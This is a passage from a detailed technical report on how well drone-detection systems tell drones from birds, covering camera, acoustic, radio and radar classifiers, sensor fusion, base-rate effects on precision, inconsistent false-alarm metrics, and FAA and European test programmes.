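Researchers have compared such methods since 2017 in the Drone-vs-Bird Detection Challenge. Entrants must write software that raises an alarm and estimates a position "only when a drone is present", according to IJCNN, the neural-network conference that hosted the 2025 edition. The videos also show birds, which should not set off an alarm. The organisers have enlarged the dataset with each edition and keep it open for non-commercial research (Coluccia, Fascista and colleagues, 2024, *The Drone-vs-Bird Detection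 Grand Challenge at ICASSP 2023*).

For the eighth edition, in 2025, entrants received 77 videos averaging 1,384 frames each, about 107,000 frames in total. The backgrounds include sky and vegetation, and some videos were shot into the sun. The labels give the position of every drone but not of the birds. Laroca and colleagues found that some labels were wrong, and that in two videos they were badly out of sync with the footage, so a detector could find the drone and still lose points. They published corrected labels.

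They scored their own method by mean average precision at 50% overlap. A detection counts as correct if the predicted and true boxes share at least half the area they cover together. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall as the confidence threshold changes, and a perfect detector scores 1.

This measure penalizes small placement errors more heavily when the drone is small. If the true box is 4 by 4 pixels and the predicted box is one pixel too far right and one too low, the boxes share 9 pixels out of 23, or 39%, and the detection counts as wrong. The same error on a box of 40 by 40 pixels leaves an overlap of 91%. A low score may therefore mean that the software found the drone but placed the box slightly off, which would hardly matter to an operator. Readers also can't tell from the score how often the software mistook a bird for a drone.

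Entrants submitted 16 algorithms in 2025, and Coluccia, Fascista and colleagues (2025), in *The Drone-vs-Bird Detection Grand Challenge at IJCNN 2025*, took the variability of the results as a sign of how complex the task is. Laroca and colleagues finished in the top three. The organisers kept the labels for the test videos to themselves, so the team measured its method on seven of the 77 videos that it had set aside:

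| Video | Whole picture only | Whole picture and segments |
|---|---|---|
| Mavic against a mountain | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Phantom 4 crossing a hillside | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| "gopro_002" | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Average of all seven | 0.55 | 0.74 |

Cutting the picture into segments helped most where the drone was small. On the hillside it made the results worse because enlarged rocks and bushes, rather than birds, looked like drones, sometimes even to the researchers.

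The average of 0.74 probably overstates the model's performance somewhat. The team swapped videos in and out of the set of seven after seeing how the model performed, to keep the set diverse. Some of the seven also have numbered names, such as "parrot_disco_distant_cross_3", which suggests the training data may have included other clips from the same session. Even so, a top-three method scored below 0.5 on two of the seven videos.

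The competition also rewards tricks that wouldn't work outside it. The runner-up in 2023 estimated how many drones each video contained and kept only that many boxes per frame. Laroca and colleagues decided against this because a live camera has no fixed clip to base the estimate on.

### Thermal and event cameras

A thermal camera records infrared radiation, so it works at night and shows contrast between a warm object and a cold sky. Warmth alone doesn't distinguish a drone from a bird, since both can be warmer than their surroundings. The pattern of heat may help, because a drone's heat comes mainly from its motors and battery, while feathers hide much of a bird's heat. But a drone's pattern changes with use, and *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System(s) (C-UAS)* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that heat from batteries significantly affects detection results.

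Thermal cameras also tend to have fewer pixels. With an image 640 pixels wide and the same 3-degree lens, a thermal camera would put 9 pixels on the 35 cm drone at 500 metres and 2 at 2 km, where the heat pattern is lost and only a warm dot remains. Developers therefore often pair thermal cameras with ordinary ones. The IEEE Signal Processing Society's *2025 VIP Cup Competition Official Document* describes a student contest with 45,000 paired infrared and colour images of drones and birds, in which entrants also had to identify what a drone was carrying.

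Each pixel in an event camera independently records when its brightness has risen or fallen by more than a set amount, to about a microsecond. A still background therefore produces no data. *Drone Detection with Event Cameras* (Magrini, Berlincioni and colleagues, 2025) explains that this design almost eliminates motion blur, which can be severe in an ordinary camera. Through the 3-degree lens, a drone crossing at 15 metres per second, 500 metres away, moves 2,200 pixels a second, so an ordinary camera with an exposure of a hundredth of a second smears it over 22 pixels, nearly half its width.

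The main cue is again motion, but in much finer detail. If software plots each change by its position in the picture and its time, a moving object leaves a trail through the cloud of points. Magrini and colleagues report that networks working directly on such clouds have been good at telling drones, birds and insects apart by how they move. Close up, an event camera can also record the flicker of propeller blades, which no bird produces.

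Some systems lose this advantage by collecting the changes into ordinary frames so that they can use existing detectors. A rotor turning 100 times a second completes five turns in a 50-millisecond frame, so the flicker averages out. Rain and snow are also difficult for event cameras, because every drop or flake that crosses the picture changes the brightness of some pixels.

### The sound of rotors

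Each time a rotor blade passes a given point it pushes a pulse of air. The pulses make a hum whose lowest strong frequency is the number of blades times the number of turns per second. The hum also contains harmonics, which are tones at two, three and more times that frequency. Ungvári, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Classification and detection of multiple UAVs using rational Gaussian wavelet neural networks*, list typical rotor speeds, from which the frequencies follow:

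| Drone | Weight | Blades per rotor | Turns per minute | Blade frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Matrice 30T | 3.7 kg | 2 | 2,500 to 4,200 | 83 to 140 Hz |
| DJI Mavic 3 Pro | 0.96 kg | 2 | 4,800 to 7,200 | 160 to 240 Hz |
| DJI Mavic Mini | 0.25 kg | 2 | 6,000 to 8,500 | 200 to 283 Hz |
| DJI Avata 2 | 0.38 kg | 3 | 9,000 to 12,000 | 450 to 600 Hz |

A drone's hum appears on a spectrogram as a stack of parallel lines that continues for as long as the drone flies. Some bird calls also contain harmonics, but the calls are short and usually change in pitch, and a gliding bird makes almost no sound. Other machines are more likely than birds to be mistaken for drones, especially those with rotors or engines, such as helicopters and motorcycles.

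Ungvári and colleagues cut their recordings into tenth-of-a-second pieces and used a small network to compare each piece with short wave-shaped templates. The network learned the shape of the templates and how far to stretch them. The stretch corresponds roughly to a frequency, so an engineer can check whether the network is responding to the rotor. The method could also recognise that more than one drone was flying. The outdoor recordings included helicopters, traffic, speech and strong wind. Wind is a particular problem because turbulence at the microphone makes mostly low-frequency noise, and a large drone such as the Matrice has its strongest tones at those frequencies.

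Microphones are cheap and work without a clear view, but their range is short. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Jeon and colleagues in which sound quality declined beyond 150 metres. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers that distance in ten seconds. Sound power falls with the square of the distance, so at 600 metres a microphone receives at most a sixteenth of the power it receives at 150 metres.

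The reported error rates are low but come from easy conditions. According to Wang and colleagues, Seo and colleagues detected more than 98% of drones with a false positive rate of 1.28%, using clean recordings of two drone models hovering. At that rate, a system that judged one sound clip every second would raise about 46 false alarms an hour from each microphone. Much of the other work that Wang and colleagues review concerns telling drone models apart, as does their own collection of recordings from 32 kinds of drone. High accuracy at that task is weak evidence of how a system would respond to a colony of gulls.

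### Why a bird never looks like a transmitter

A radio receiver picks up the signals that a drone exchanges with its controller, such as steering commands, position reports and video. Birds don't send these, and even a bird wearing a researcher's tracking tag doesn't transmit a drone's control signal, so the receiver rarely mistakes a bird for a drone. It can, however, confuse drones with Wi-Fi routers, Bluetooth devices and other equipment that uses the same frequencies.

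Software first checks for a signal above the background noise. It then measures features such as how the signal's power is distributed and how much it varies, and compares them with those of known transmitters. Wang and colleagues report an accuracy above 96% for one such method, from a study by Ezuma and colleagues, and up to 100% for neural networks that detect drones in a public set of recordings. Radio can also reveal the drone's model and, unlike an echo or photograph of the drone, the pilot's location.

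However, a drone that flies a stored route by itself need not transmit anything, and a pilot can steer a drone through an optical fibre that carries the commands and video. Ungvári and colleagues note that radio methods cannot identify either kind. Encryption and rapid switching between frequencies make other drones harder to recognise, and some countries' laws restrict radio monitoring.

Silence is therefore only weak evidence that an object is a bird. Suppose a radar tracks 90 birds and 10 drones, and half the drones transmit nothing. The receiver will pick up no signal from 95 objects, 5 of them drones. A silent object then has about a 5% chance of being a drone, compared with 10% before the check. If all ten drones were silent, the chance would stay at 10%.

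A radio signal can also mislead if the software matches it to the wrong object. If a hobbyist's drone behind a hill is transmitting from the same direction as a gull on the radar, the receiver correctly detects a drone, but the software may label the gull as the drone.

### From a radar track to a combined score

Stephanie Johnson, Hunter Moore and Michael Porter reviewed 33 studies of five detection technologies in the *International Journal of Critical Infrastructure Protection* in 2026. According to Parker (2026), in *Why Detecting Small Drones Is Harder Than It Seems*, they found that no single technology stays reliable in all degraded conditions. The technologies appear to perform much better in controlled trials than where there are obstacles and signals arrive by several paths. The review averages fewer than seven studies per technology, so it is better evidence for this general point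 than for any ranking of sensors.

Engineers usually respond by combining sensors, which they call fusion. DSIAC's *Detection and Classification of Small UAS for Threat Neutralization*, published by a US defence information centre, describes the typical arrangement, in which a sensor that covers a wide area detects a possible drone and directs one with a narrower view towards it. For example, the radar that scored the gull at the beginning of this report 0.62 for "drone" from two kilometres away could direct a narrower sensor towards the bird.

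The radar sends the gull's direction, height and distance to the camera, which turns towards the gull. The camera's 3-degree lens covers a width of 105 metres at that distance, so the camera will miss the gull if the direction is wrong by more than 1.5 degrees. When the detector finds an object in the picture, the software checks that its movement matches what the radar track predicts, since another bird may be in view. The gull's 1.3-metre wingspan covers up to 48 pixels, enough to show wings, and the camera's classifier gives the gull a score of 0.10 for "drone".

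One way to combine the scores is to convert each into odds and multiply the odds. A score of 0.62 means odds of 0.62 to 0.38, or 1.63, and a score of 0.10 means odds of 0.11. The product is 0.18, which converts back to a score of 0.15, so the system would not declare the gull a drone at a threshold of 0.5. If the camera had given 0.90, the combined score would have been 0.94. The method assumes that the scores are true probabilities, that both classifiers treat drones and birds as equally common beforehand, and that their errors are unrelated.

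Fusion can also start earlier, with one network receiving data from several sensors at once. *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (Khanfor, Hamadi and colleagues, 2026) suggests combining visible, infrared, sound and radio data on computers near the sensors to tell drones from birds.

### What a second check is worth

Suppose a camera joins the radar in the earlier example of 10 drones and 90 birds, with the same recall and false positive rate. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same bird in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of cases. The results depend on how the system combines the two declarations:

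| Rule | Drones declared | Birds declared drones | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar alone | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Both must agree | 8.1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Either is enough | 9.9 | 17.1 | 37% |

Requiring agreement removes nine out of ten false declarations and, when only one object in a hundred is a drone, raises precision from about 8% to 45%. But the system misses 19% of drones instead of 10%, and the second look takes time. Laroca and colleagues report that, in practice, Svanström and colleagues got significantly fewer false positives when two sensors had to confirm each detection.

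The gain shrinks when the same conditions affect both sensors. Suppose nine birds in ten are close and clearly visible, and each sensor mistakes 5% of them for drones. The tenth is distant or in front of trees, and there each sensor is wrong 55% of the time. Each sensor's overall false positive rate is still 10%:

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.10

But the rate at which both are wrong about the same bird is:

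0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 0.0325

That is more than three times the 1% obtained by multiplying the two overall rates, even though the sensors' errors are independent within each group. About 93% of the remaining false declarations come from the difficult tenth of the birds. In a trial that used only close, clearly visible birds, both sensors would be wrong on just 0.25% of them.

Distance is the most common shared condition, because it weakens the rotor's echo and reduces the number of pixels. Fog affects radar less but can make a visible-light camera useless, and thick fog also degrades a thermal camera's picture. If the system still requires both the radar and the camera to classify an object as a drone, it will miss every drone the fog hides. If it accepts the radar's classification alone, the false positive rate returns to 10%. Multiplying odds works here only if the camera's classifier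 gives an unreadable picture a score of 0.5, which leaves the radar's score unchanged. A classifier trained only on clear pictures of birds and drones may give a grey blur a score near 0 or 1.

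## What the reported error rates mean in use

A classifier that mistakes only one non-drone in a thousand for a drone can still raise hundreds of false alarms a day, because radars track so many objects. Ahmad and colleagues counted the tracks that a Gamekeeper radar formed over 24 hours at each of six sites in Britain and France. The last column shows how many false alarms an error rate of one in a thousand would produce.

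| Site | Tracks per hour | False alarms per day at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| National airport, semi-rural | 6,532 | 157 |
| Dense urban, overlooking a major city | 6,803 | 163 |
| Villages and small towns | 9,205 | 221 |
| International airport, urban and industrial | 9,394 | 225 |
| Semi-rural, with major roads | 9,863 | 237 |
| Urban and rural, with major roads and towns | 11,184 | 268 |

An operator would get a false alarm about every nine minutes at the quietest site and every five at the busiest. At peak times, the radar can form more than 15,000 tracks an hour. There are fewer objects than tracks because a bird gets a new track number when its track breaks, but every new track is another chance for a false alarm. Nobody recorded what all the objects were, but Ahmad and colleagues concluded from their heights, speeds and locations that they were real and not noise.

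### Why accuracy misleads when drones are rare

Suppose a radar tracks 8,000 objects in an hour and one of them is a drone. A system that finds the drone but raises eight false alarms classifies 7,992 objects correctly, so its accuracy is 99.9%. A program that never labels anything a drone classifies 7,999 correctly, for an accuracy of 99.99%. The useless program scores higher because accuracy counts a missed drone and a false alarm equally, and nearly all the objects are not drones.

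Researchers often report the F1 score as well, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 leaves out the thousands of birds and cars that the system correctly rejects. The program that never declares a drone has a recall of zero, so its F1 is zero. The system with eight false alarms has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/9, so its F1 is 0.2. If the same system were tested on equal numbers of drones and non-drones, its F1 would be above 0.99. Ahmad and colleagues warn that accuracy and F1 can both exceed 95% while false alarms overwhelm the operators.

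The formula given earlier for precision, in terms of recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, is a form of Bayes' rule:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The rule is easier to use with odds:

odds after a declaration = (*r* / *f*) × odds before it

With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, a declaration multiplies the odds by nine. If one object in a thousand is a drone, the odds rise from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 111. The table gives the precision of three systems that all have a recall of 90%:

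| Drones among tracked objects | False positive rate 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8% |

When drones become ten times rarer, the false positive rate must also fall to about a tenth to keep precision the same. Raising recall helps very little. In the fourth row of the first column, detecting every drone would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1%.

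A manufacturer can therefore state a system's recall and false positive rate under given conditions, but not its precision at a customer's site. Most of a radar's drone alarms might be correct at a base under daily drone attack, while nearly all of the same radar's alarms might be false at a provincial airport. Precision also changes with the season, because migration increases the number of birds relative to drones.

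### What an experimental classifier did in 25 trials

Ahmad and colleagues report false alarms per hour, which makes the trials they describe unusually informative. Each of the 25 recordings lasted 5 to 16 minutes and contained up to 6,300 tracks and one test drone, whose position the researchers knew from its GPS. The classifier sorted more than 55,000 tracks in all. It chose whichever category had the higher score, and a single wrong update was enough to count as a false alarm.

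| Measure | Average result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.97 |
| F1 | 0.85 |
| Recall, per radar update | 0.83 |
| Drones declared at least once | 0.98 |
| Average confidence score for drones | 0.76 |
| Delay before a drone's track was declared | 9.15 seconds |
| False positive measure | 0.02 |
| False alarms per hour | 3.4 |
| False alarms per 100 tracks | 0.03 |

Ahmad and colleagues say explicitly that nobody should take these as the commercial radar's figures.

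At 3.4 false alarms an hour, the four hours of recordings produce about 14. If the classifier declared 98% of the 25 drones, that makes 24.5 drones:

precision = 24.5 / (24.5 + 13.6) = 64%

The 98% can't be a simple count of 25 flights, because 24 out of 25 would be 96% and 25 out of 25 would be 100%. The researchers presumably averaged it in some other way. This makes little difference here, since precision would be 64% with 24 drones and 65% with 25.

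A precision of 64% is quite good for a radar working alone among 55,000 tracks. But the researchers flew a drone in every recording, about one every ten minutes, which is far more often than drones appear at most airports.

### The same classifier with one drone a day

Suppose the classifier runs all day with the same error rates, and one drone appears. It would raise 3.4 × 24 = 81.6 false alarms:

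precision = 0.98 / (0.98 + 81.6) = 1.2%

About 82 of every 83 declarations would be wrong, even though the classifier and its threshold are unchanged. For half of its declarations to be correct, the classifier could raise only about one false alarm a day. Ahmad and colleagues consider that unachievable with radar alone in mixed urban and rural areas. A second sensor that rejected nine in ten false alarms and confirmed nine in ten drones would raise precision to about 10%, if its errors were independent of the radar's.

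Whether 82 false alarms a day are tolerable depends on what each one sets off. If each one turns a camera towards the object and an operator spends 30 seconds checking the picture, they take up about 41 minutes a day. If each one closes a runway for ten minutes, they close it for more than 13 hours a day. The same precision may be high enough for directing a camera but far too low for firing a weapon, and a decision to fire would also have to meet a legal standard of certainty.

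The 1.2% precision is a rough estimate. The trials averaged nearly 14,000 tracks an hour, more than the hourly average over a full day at any of the six sites. If false alarms rise in proportion to the number of tracks, the rate of 0.03 per 100 tracks gives about 47 a day at the quietest site, and precision rises to 2%. The trials also produced only fourteen false alarms. Even if these were independent of one another, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere between about two and six an hour.

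The false alarm figure also doesn't measure how often the classifier mistakes birds for drones, because the radar was tracking cars, pedestrians and other objects too, and Ahmad and colleagues do not report the false alarms from each separately. They had no independent record of the birds, so they counted every track that did not match the test drone as a non-drone. If a hobbyist had been flying a drone nearby without their knowledge, correctly identifying it would have counted as a false alarm. The source of the false alarms matters because the remedies differ. Raising the threshold near busy roads, as Ahmad and colleagues suggest, would remove some false alarms from cars but would not reduce those from gulls over a field.

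The 98% applies only to drones that the radar was already tracking. The delay of 9.15 seconds is measured from the start of a track, not from when the drone enters the area, and it excludes tracks that the classifier never recognised. A drone flying at 15 metres per second would cover about 137 metres in that time.

### One set of errors, several error rates

Readers who want to repeat such calculations have to check what each measure counts. "False alarm rate" alone has at least three meanings. Ahmad and colleagues use it for the number of non-drone tracks declared drones per hour. Mahmoud, Ramli and colleagues (2024), in *Radar Spectrum Analysis and Machine Learning-Based Classification for Identity-Based Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, use it for what is usually called the false positive rate. Mohamoud, van de Pol and colleagues (2024), in *An Objective-Driven Test Method for Comparative Performance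 Evaluation of Commercial DTI Solutions*, use it for the share of all alarms that are false, which is one minus precision. The 14 false alarms from the 25 trials give a different number under each definition:

| Definition | Used by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per hour | Ahmad and colleagues | 3.4 |
| Share of non-drones declared drones | Mahmoud and colleagues | 0.025% |
| Share of alarms that are false | Mohamoud and colleagues | 36% |

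A buyer who compared a "false alarm rate" of 0.025% from one brochure with 36% from another could be looking at the same performance.

Measures within one study can also have different denominators. In Ahmad and colleagues' results, the false positive measure is 0.02, although only 14 of 55,000 tracks caused false alarms. The printed formula may explain the discrepancy, because it adds up the shares of wrong updates for all non-drone tracks in a recording without dividing by the number of tracks. If 0.02 were the share of tracks that the classifier got wrong, there would have been 1,100 false alarms. If it were the average share of wrong updates per track, there would have been at least that many, because one wrong update was enough for a false alarm. Using 0.02 as *f* in Bayes' rule, with 25 drones among 55,000 tracks, would give a precision of about 2% instead of 64%.

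The accuracy of 0.97 is not per track, since about 14 errors in 55,000 tracks would give 99.97%. The F1 of 0.85 and recall of 0.83 imply a precision of roughly 87%, which also differs from the 64% per track. These differences would make sense if the reported figures were calculated per update, because a drone recognised in hundreds of updates would count hundreds of times, while a bird may be mistaken for a drone in only one. All of these figures could be correct, but the precision calculation above works only because it divides the number of drones declared as drones by the number of all objects declared as drones, counting each object once.

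### A perfect score without any birds

Mahmoud and colleagues report the highest laboratory score, 100% accuracy with zero false alarms, and describe their best classifier as well suited to real-time monitoring. They simulated a 77 GHz radar observing three drone models, the DJI Matrice 600, Matrice 300 and Phantom 4. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to tell the drones apart. It correctly classified all 132 test samples, 44 of each model.

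The test included no birds, so a "false alarm" meant mistaking one drone for another, for example a Phantom for a Matrice. The result is some evidence that the simulated drones produce different signals, but it doesn't show whether the classifier would mistake a gull for a drone.

Another classifier in the study had a reported accuracy of 72%, although it put only 77 of the 132 samples (58%) in the right category. The reported figure is higher because Mahmoud and colleagues treated each drone model as a separate yes-or-no question. Mistaking a Phantom for a Matrice 300 therefore counted as two wrong answers and one right one, since the drone was not a Matrice 600. By this method, random guessing would score 56%, even though it would pick the right model only about a third of the time.

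A perfect score on the test's 132 birds would not have shown that the error rate was low enough. If a classifier makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. For 132 trials that is 2.3%, which at 8,000 tracks an hour would mean more than 180 false alarms an hour. To show that the false positive rate was below one in 10,000, researchers would need to test about 30,000 independent non-drones without a single error. Few laboratory collections of birds are near that size.

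### Balanced tests and shared recordings

Researchers often train and test classifiers on roughly equal numbers of drones and birds, because a network trained on one drone for every 10,000 birds could learn to label every object a bird. Balanced tests also measure recall and the false positive rate efficiently, but the precision they measure applies only to a sky in which half the objects are drones.

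The confidence scores have the same problem. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of birds and drones gives an object a 0.9 score for being a drone, and that this is the correct probability for that mix, so the odds are 9 to 1. If only one object in a thousand is a drone in use, the odds become 9 to 999, which is less than a 1% chance. The object would need a score of 0.999 to have an even chance of being a drone. An operator who sees "90% drone" on the screen could easily believe that the chance is 90%.

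Recall and the false positive rate can themselves look too good if the training and test pictures come from the same recordings. Two pictures taken a few seconds apart show the same object at nearly the same distance, against the same background, so the network can score well by recognising a flight from its training data instead of learning what drones have in common.

Suppose researchers cut each flight into five-second pictures and randomly assign two-thirds to training and one-third to testing. A test picture from the middle of a flight has one neighbour on each side. The chance that both neighbours are in the test set is 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine, so the chance that at least one is in the training set is eight in nine.

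Researchers can avoid this by keeping each flight entirely in one set. Atkinson, Jahangir and colleagues (2023) did so in *The role of target signatures in bird-drone classification*, using two radars at the University of Birmingham. This test is fairer but still easier than one at a new site, because the same three drone models appear in both sets. It measures how the network handles new flights by familiar drone models.

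The same difficulty arises with cameras, since neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. *EventRadar* (2026), a field study of an event-camera system that looks for drones 700 metres to 1.5 km away, avoids random sampling of frames and groups its tests by distance and conditions. It also reports false positives per period, but only for periods in which a drone was present. This is useful for judging how often the system mistakes other objects for drones when a drone is present, but it doesn't measure how often the system would raise an alarm over an empty airfield.

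Measuring how often a system raises false alarms requires examining recordings without drones. *Drone Detection and Tracking in Real-Time by Fusion of Different Sensing Modalities* (2022) describes a frame-by-frame review of ten minutes of such video, in which one of the false detections was a cloud. This is the right kind of test, but it is very short. A system with one false alarm a day would raise none in 143 of every 144 ten-minute periods, on average, and even a system with six a day would usually raise none in a ten-minute test.

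### Errors on birds in both directions

Atkinson and colleagues provide one of the clearer measurements of how often a radar classifier confuses birds with drones, and drones with birds. They retrained an existing neural network on 7,256 spectrograms, each covering five seconds, and tested it on 3,632 others:

| True label | Pictures | Called a bird | Called a drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1,818 | 90.1% | 9.9% |
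| Drone | 1,814 | 10.0% | 90.0% |

The network misclassified about 180 bird pictures as drones and about 180 drone pictures as birds. Its precision was 90% with nearly equal numbers of bird and drone pictures, but it would be lower where drones are rare.

The chance of mistaking a bird for a drone at least once would probably be higher than 9.9%, because the radar may follow a bird for much longer than the five seconds each picture covers. In one minute it produces 12 pictures. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error in that minute would be 1 − 0.901¹², or 71%. If the network always misjudged the same birds and never the others, the chance would remain 9.9%. The true figure is probably in between, since some birds presumably look more like drones than others. A system could reduce it by requiring several drone classifications in a row, but it would then take longer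 to recognise real drones.

The bird labels are the weakest part of the test. Only 137 of the 1,818 bird pictures came from three flights by birds released for the purpose. The rest came from wild birds, and nobody had verified what most of them were. Some of the errors may therefore be wrong labels, and the network may also have been trained on wrong labels. Atkinson and colleagues don't know how much flocks affect the results.

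The drone labels are reliable because the researchers flew the drones themselves, but they do not report errors separately for each drone model. The rotor signal of the smallest, a DJI Mavic Mini 2, was too weak to show up in the spectrogram they published, while those of the two larger drones were clearly visible. If most of the errors came from the Mini, the 90% figure would greatly understate how well the network recognises large drones and overstate how well it recognises small ones.

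The 9.9% and the 0.03 false alarms per 100 tracks in the 25 trials do not show that one classifier is hundreds of times better than the other, because the first is a share of bird pictures and the second is a share of all tracks. Many of those tracks may have been cars or other objects that were easier to reject than birds.

### Airport trials in the United States

Tests not run by the manufacturer would avoid some of these problems. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the largest such programme with published details. Testing began in February 2022 and was due to continue until 30 September 2023, according to the FAA's *Airport Safety and Airspace Hazard Mitigation and Enforcement (Section 383)*. *Section 383 Update and UAS Detection System Process*, a presentation by Lyons and Patterson (2024), reports 14,772 drone flights with a fleet of 42 drones at five airports: Atlantic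 City, Syracuse, Huntsville, Rickenbacker and Seattle. The FAA evaluated 21 technologies for detecting drones and nine for stopping them.

The "success rate" in the presentation was 62% for detecting drones and 33% for stopping them. These are the shares of technologies that completed the programme (13 of 21 and three of nine), not of drones detected or stopped. Defense Daily's *FAA Drone Detection And Mitigation Testing Shows Mixed Results* makes the same distinction and adds that the FAA was still analysing actual performance.

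Lyons and Patterson list "extraneous signals" among their early observations but give no false alarm rates and no results for birds. The large number of flights should allow the FAA to measure recall well, but false alarms depend on how long the systems ran and what else was in the sky. Six companies failed to complete the programme, mainly because of radio-frequency problems or poor performance, and seven others withdrew before signing contracts. The systems that finished are therefore probably better, on average, than those on the market as a whole.

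The FAA planned to use the data to give airports a minimum performance standard for such systems. An advisory committee has also recommended minimum standards, and protocols for testing detection systems at airports, according to AAAE's *FAA Releases UAS Detection and Mitigation ARC Report*.

Testing has continued since, but the accounts of these tests describe procedures and equipment and give no error rates. In April 2025 the FAA tested detection systems at Cape May, New Jersey, as part of an expansion beyond airports, according to The War Zone's *FAA Testing Drone Detection Systems In New Jersey*. An FAA notice (2026) describes field tests of several systems from 20 to 24 April 2026, in which testers collected performance data. From 13 to 17 July, FAA staff observed tests that the Transportation Security Administration ran at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, according to the FAA's *TSA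 cUAS Testing Support* (2026).

### The European test method

European researchers have published a method for such tests, but not the results. Mohamoud and colleagues, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, write that manufacturers' performance claims are "currently not supported by evidence" and that different test methods make comparison hard or impossible. They helped to develop a common method in the EU-funded project COURAGEOUS. Work on turning it into a European document began in August 2023 (CEN-CENELEC, 2024), and CEN published the result, *CWA 18150:2024* (2024), on 16 October 2024. It is a pre-standard, an agreed document that may later become a full standard.

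In this method, testers compare what each system reports with where the drones actually were, without examining the system's software. They calculate measures such as how soon the system detects a drone and how much of the flight it tracks, convert each to a score between 0 and 1, and combine the scores using weights that the customer chooses.

The weights can change which system scores higher. Suppose system A scores 0.95 for finding drones and 0.40 for avoiding false alarms, while system B scores 0.75 and 0.90. A prison that gives finding drones 80% of the weight would prefer A, by 0.84 to 0.78. An airport that weights both equally would prefer B, by 0.83 to 0.68. It makes sense for the two customers to use different weights because they have different problems, but a combined score is of little use to a third customer who doesn't know the weights.

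*Standardized Evaluation of Counter-drone Systems* (Doroftei, Petsioti and colleagues, 2025) describes the ten scenarios behind the method, including a prison, an airport, a stadium and a maritime border. It reports three trials, at Athens airport, a Belgian military base and a Spanish test centre. The drones carried GPS loggers, and most followed planned routes. Police units also flew some without telling the companies the routes, to produce more erratic movements. INTERPOL's *Project Courageous* describes the same three trials, with a task that includes locating the pilot as well as the drone.

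More than 20 systems took part in two of the trials, according to Mohamoud and colleagues, but their agreement with the companies keeps the results confidential. Doroftei and colleagues withhold their data because the systems protect critical infrastructure, which makes the data security-sensitive. The secrecy is understandable, since a list of the drones that a particular radar misses would help an attacker, but it leaves outsiders with only manufacturers' claims and academic experiments. Publishing only false alarm rates, without naming the systems, would reveal less and still help airports plan.

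INTERPOL has also run its own countermeasure exercise. Doroftei and colleagues cite its 2022 report when discussing earlier trials at critical sites. They say that such trials are very costly and that their results do not transfer easily to other places. They also describe a conflict between fair comparison, which needs controlled, repeatable conditions, and the customer's need to know how a system performs around the clock and in all weather. Short trials with planned flights are better suited to fair comparison, but false alarms from birds depend mostly on round-the-clock, all-weather performance.

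Doroftei and colleagues list several other organisations that are writing standards. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, covers the performance of airport detection systems in its ED-322 document. They also list work by the International Organization for Standardization, Germany's DIN and Britain's National Protective Security Authority. These efforts may eventually give "false alarm rate" a single meaning.

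A common definition would not by itself produce error rates for birds. In the COURAGEOUS trials, the testers judged every system against GPS loggers on the drones, but the birds carried no loggers. If a system reports a drone where no logger was flying, the testers can count a false alarm, but they can't tell whether a bird caused it or how many other birds the system correctly ignored.

Atkinson and colleagues have tried a fairly cheap way to fill that gap. An observer picks a landmark, such as a tall building, and records the time, direction, height and approximate distance of each bird that crosses the line between observer and landmark. The researchers then look for a radar track that crossed the line in the same direction at about the same time. By 2023 they had done this in 12 sessions in Birmingham. The method works only for birds that a person can see, so it would miss most of those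 flying at night or several kilometres away.

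## Conditions and drone designs that defeat the classifiers

A classifier learns from recordings of particular drones and birds, at particular distances and in particular places. Its error rate can change when any of these changes. Researchers have measured the effect of weaker signals most carefully.

### Weak signals

Dale, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *SNR-dependent drone classification using convolutional neural networks*, trained AlexNet, an eight-layer image-recognition network, on spectrograms from a Gamekeeper radar, half of them of birds and half of one drone model, the DJI Inspire 1. They added random noise to the test spectrograms to imitate distance. Doubling the distance reduces an echo's power by 12 decibels, to a sixteenth, and quadrupling the distance reduces it by 24 decibels.

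Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 95.5% with noise equivalent to doubling the distance, and to 81.3% with noise equivalent to quadrupling it. It fell more for drones than for birds. The strongest rotor echoes were on average 15 decibels weaker than the body's, so when noise had reduced the body's signal-to-noise ratio from 44 to 20 decibels, the rotor's was only about 5. The network had learned to identify drones by their rotor lines, and when those faded it tended to classify drones as birds.

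Two much deeper networks, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, were right only about half the time at the highest noise level, no better than guessing. All six networks in the comparison had done well on clear pictures, so a buyer who tested them only on clear pictures would not have found this weakness.

Training on noisier pictures recovered much of the loss. Dale and colleagues used an automatic search to choose how much noise to add to what share of the training pictures. In the best mix, 57% of the pictures had 12 decibels of added noise and only 2% had none, and accuracy at the highest noise level rose to 92.4%. That figure may be slightly too high, because the search scored each mix on test data.

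Added noise is also a milder test than real distance, because a radar beam widens as it travels and a distant drone is more likely to share it with birds, cars and other clutter. Dale (2023), in *Deep learning for radar classification of drones*, later used recordings from increasingly demanding environments, and accuracy again fell with the signal-to-noise ratio. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Robust Classification of Drones* (2022) reports that weak signals limit how small or distant a drone can be and still be classified reliably by radar.

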